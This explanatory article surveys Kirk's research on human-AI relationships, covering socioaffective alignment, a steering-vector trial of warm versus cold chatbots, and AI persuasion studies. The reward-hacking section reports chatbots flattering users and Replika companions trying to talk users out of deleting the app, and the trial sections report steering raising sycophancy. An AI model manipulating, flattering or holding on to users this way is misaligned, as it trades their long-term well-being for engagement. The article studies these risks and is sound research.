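Meta AI funded both PRISM and *Personalisation within bounds* through a grant for research on feedback between people and models. Microsoft gave PRISM a grant for computing. New York University, where Kirk was a visiting academic, passed on money from the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy for annotation. He He of New York University co-authored PRISM.

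The Oxford Internet Institute does not name Kirk's projects with Google and OpenAI. Both companies, along with Anthropic, Cohere and others, gave the PRISM team research access or credits, so several companies supported a study that ranked their own models. There is no obvious sign that this support led to a favourable result, since Oxford researchers led the data collection and analysis, and OpenAI's models ranked lower than they did on Chatbot Arena.

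It is unclear whether Kirk has finished her DPhil. The institute's profile of her dates from her fourth year, probably 2024–25, and gives no thesis title or completion date.

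## What has she worked on at the UK AI Security Institute?

As a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Kirk studies how chatbots affect the people who talk to them, sometimes over several weeks. The British government set up AISI to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, according to the institute's *Our Research Agenda*. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and much of its work involves testing whether models can do dangerous things, such as carry out cyber-attacks. Kirk's papers deal with subjects similar to those in the "Human Influence" category of AISI's blog, which has posts on persuasion, flattery and whether people want AI to behave like a person.

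She had joined by February 2025, when one of her papers listed her employer as the UK AI Safety Institute. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. The latest evidence that she works there is a paper from June 2026, which lists her at both Oxford and AISI.

### Socioaffective alignment

At AISI, Kirk has studied conflicts within one person, such as when someone enjoys using a chatbot today but regrets the time spent on it a year later. Her earlier doctoral work was mostly about disagreement between people.

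Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that a lasting relationship with an AI can change both what a user wants and how the user judges the AI. Developers who train models on human feedback usually treat a user's preferences as fixed. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to plan evenings with friends, and a year later would rather spend those evenings talking to it. The chatbot gives him what he now wants and he rates it highly, but it helped to produce both the wish and the rating.

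Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how it and its user influence each other socially and emotionally. Kirk developed the idea with Iason Gabriel, Summerfield, Vidgen and Hale, and they published it in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* in May 2025. The argument draws on the philosophy of alignment, Gabriel's field, and on research into how the brain responds to social rewards, which is closer to Summerfield's. The AISI page for the paper credits only the two AISI researchers, Kirk and Summerfield.

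The paper first explains why people might feel close to a program. Earlier research suggests that people respond socially to a machine when it gives social cues, such as jokes or greetings, and seems to speak for itself instead of passing on someone else's messages. People in Britain spend almost five hours a day on their phones but don't feel close to them, because a phone mostly carries messages from other people. ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, met both conditions. The secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him build it for months, but she still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

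A relationship needs more than one such exchange. Kirk and her co-authors take three features from the psychology of human relationships: each side's behaviour affects the other, neither can be replaced without loss, and past exchanges shape later ones. They expected interactions with chatbots to seem more like this as the chatbots remembered their users and did more tasks for them. A user's belief in the relationship is enough to change the user's behaviour, even if the AI feels nothing.

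### Social reward hacking and three dilemmas

In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. The paper repeats the well-known example of a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to earn more reward for cleaning up. In social reward hacking, an AI uses social cues to win short-term rewards, such as longer chats, personal disclosures or better ratings, while harming the user's long-term well-being.

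Flattery is one candidate, since developers train models on people's approval and people tend to approve of praise. Another is a companion chatbot that discourages its user from leaving. Replika's chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. A company might design such behaviour deliberately, but training can also produce it unintentionally. Kirk and colleagues think the unintended kind may be the most worrying, because there is no scammer to find and stop.

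A developer who wanted to avoid all this would still have to decide what is good for the user. The paper sets out three dilemmas, each linked to a basic psychological need:

- **Present and future selves.** An assistant that writes a student's essay helps tonight but may leave the student less able to write next year. The need at stake is competence. One remedy is deliberate friction, such as making the student attempt the essay first.
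- **Autonomy.** An assistant can help someone choose among too many options, but its advice may also change what that person wants. It is hard to say when such a change is legitimate and when the AI has had undue influence.
- **AI and human company.** A companion may comfort a lonely person, but lonely people also tend to become more attached to AI. They could come to rely on it more and see other people less.

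The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Its evidence on the effects of current chatbots comes from other researchers' studies, users' accounts and usage figures, including 20,000 queries a second at Character.AI, a companion service. Heavy use shows that people like these services, but not whether the services leave them better or worse off. High ratings can't show this either, because they may result from social reward hacking. To find out, researchers have to follow real users over time and measure their well-being separately, which Kirk's next large project did.

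### How the steering-vector trials worked

From April to June 2025, Kirk and her team gave people chatbots that varied in friendliness and measured the effects. They reported the results that December in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The friendlier, "relationship-seeking" versions acted like companions. They joked, showed emotion, talked about themselves, showed interest in the user and sometimes claimed to have had life experiences. The colder versions were formal and did none of this.

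The team controlled the behaviour with a steering vector. As an LLM processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = original activations + λv.

Here v is the vector and λ is the dose, which was −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. Positive doses made the model more relationship-seeking, negative doses made it less so, and zero left it unchanged. The team used the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and added the vector at layer 31.

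To find v, they had LLMs write thousands of test cases with pairs of replies, one friendly and one formal. Training then looked for a vector that increased this quantity:

log[p(friendly, with v) / p(friendly, without v)] − log[p(formal, with v) / p(formal, without v)].

The quantity grows when adding v makes the friendly reply more likely and the formal one less likely. During training, the program randomly switched between adding and subtracting v, and subtracting it had to have the opposite effect, so one vector could produce both the warm and the cold models.

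The team could simply have given the chatbot a written instruction to be friendly, but a participant could undo it by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. In simulations of such requests, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. However, that test used steering strengths of ±1.5, stronger than any in the main trials.

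A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the model remained coherent and seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose. It also became more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree), with sycophancy on a standard test rising from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The main trials therefore can't fully separate the effects of relationship-seeking from those of sycophancy.

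For the longer trial, the team recruited 2,028 British adults through Prolific, in a sample that matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person a dose, a subject (personal and emotional matters or British policy debates) and a model with or without memory of earlier chats. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

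### A survey of AI companionship

Before the four-week trial, the team asked participants about their use of AI. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used products designed for companionship, so rules that covered only companion apps would miss most of this use.

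The 33% figure includes anyone who sought emotional support from a chatbot even once that year, which is very different from having an AI companion. The figure could also be too high if people who do paid tasks online use AI more than other adults of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

### Liking and wanting

Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this pattern in people's conversations with AI. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the AI, and wanting mainly by how sad they felt each week that the conversations had finished.

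The table compares the average for the two positive doses with the average for the two negative ones. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.40 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.44 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations finished | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 |
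| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| The AI was more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.01 |

People found relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the colder AI in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They grew tired of the friendly models and came to like the formal ones more than they had at first. Developers typically collect ratings after one conversation, so they would overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly chatbot a month later.

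Wanting did not fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose for everyone, and faster with relationship-seeking AI, while participants felt less understood as the month went on. Those who had talked to relationship-seeking AI also ended the month more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. People who had only one session showed no such effect.

The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than the evidence for fading appeal. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, and people can be sad to lose something pleasant without craving it. The team also let participants use their own time to say goodbye to the AI at the end. About 44% did, but the rate did not differ significantly overall between the warm and cold models. Participants were paid to follow a timetable, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have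 chosen to talk to a friendly chatbot more often.

Liking and attachment both peaked at a friendliness setting of around +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because a program that claims a life story is off-putting. The team also had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that models were becoming more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of +0.28, already fairly close to the peak.

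Memory had little effect, although Kirk and her co-authors had argued that personalisation would make an AI feel more like a partner in a relationship. Chatbots that remembered earlier conversations were no more engaging or likeable than those that didn't, and people were only about three points more likely to see them as a friend. Among models without memory, relationship-seeking ones seemed more personalised than cold ones, so a friendly manner may create much of the impression of being known. Kirk and her co-authors had made the same prediction about AI that carries out tasks for its user, which the trial did not test.

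### Did anyone come to harm?

Relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on psychosocial health after a month. The team combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being into two scores. The difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out large average benefits or harms from four weeks of short daily chats. People felt a little better immediately after talking to relationship-seeking AI, but this benefit shrank over the month.

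People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group was no worse off than people who had only one session, while the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional chats displaced something more useful rather than doing direct damage. But they did not randomly assign people between the one-session and four-week trials, so people in the two trials may have differed in other ways.

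An average can hide harm to a minority. The team therefore sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. In 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern the team called a signal of dependency formation. They then calculated the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure).

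For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking (warm) model instead of a relationship-avoiding (cold) one, one more would show the pattern. That is a difference of a little over 4 percentage points, and together with the reported odds ratio it implies a risk of about 25% with warm models and 21% with cold ones. The number fell to 11 when a warm model that had emotional conversations was compared with a cold model that discussed politics.

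"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome, and the figure is better read as an early warning than as a rate of addiction. A participant fitted the pattern if one trend rose and the other fell, and the main measure of wanting was the same question about sadness on which scores rose mostly in the last week. Nobody diagnosed these participants with anything, and about a fifth of those with cold, formal chatbots also fitted the pattern.

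Researchers disagree about whether addiction is the right concept. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* concludes that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, describes work that defines generative AI addiction partly by difficulty in stopping and compares it with social media addiction. Kirk's trial did not measure difficulty in stopping, because the sessions ended on schedule. By contrast, *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could worsen psychosis in vulnerable people. The article is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations.

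Kirk and colleagues take a position between these, writing that displacement of healthier activities may explain their results better than severe dependency does. They acknowledge that vulnerable users may face greater dangers, but a trial of the general adult population, with no one under 18, provides little evidence about those users. The team also tested only one model, which was released in 2024 and was far smaller than the leading systems of the time. Newer chatbots may be better at keeping people's interest, or their developers may have designed them to do less to keep it.

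### Medical advice and persuasion

Kirk has also studied what happens when people use chatbots to help them make decisions. Her co-author Andrew Bean led a study of medical advice. In its headline announcing the study in February 2026, the Oxford Internet Institute described chatbots as less helpful than search engines. The press reported that lay people who used AI to interpret symptoms usually got them wrong. A model's score on medical questions is therefore a poor guide to how well its users will do.

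Chatbots are effective at persuasion. Belluzzo and colleagues ran 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters, with five raters scoring each debate. The model won about half its debates and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but no higher on how convincing or original it was.

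Newer models did much better in a larger AISI project. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured changes of opinion directly instead of asking judges who had won. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat on another topic, and how much further AI moved it.

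| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

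Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The result therefore applies less to spoken argument, where words can't be delivered that quickly, than to online chat. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

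Those participants had no existing relationship with the AI and usually talked to it for about a quarter of an hour. In her paper on socioaffective alignment, Kirk had warned that studies of single exchanges might underestimate how persuasive an AI could be once someone had a relationship with it. The four-week trial could test this because participants discussed moral dilemmas with their AI each week, as well as whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity and whether to stay in the study. The team left those results for a separate paper.
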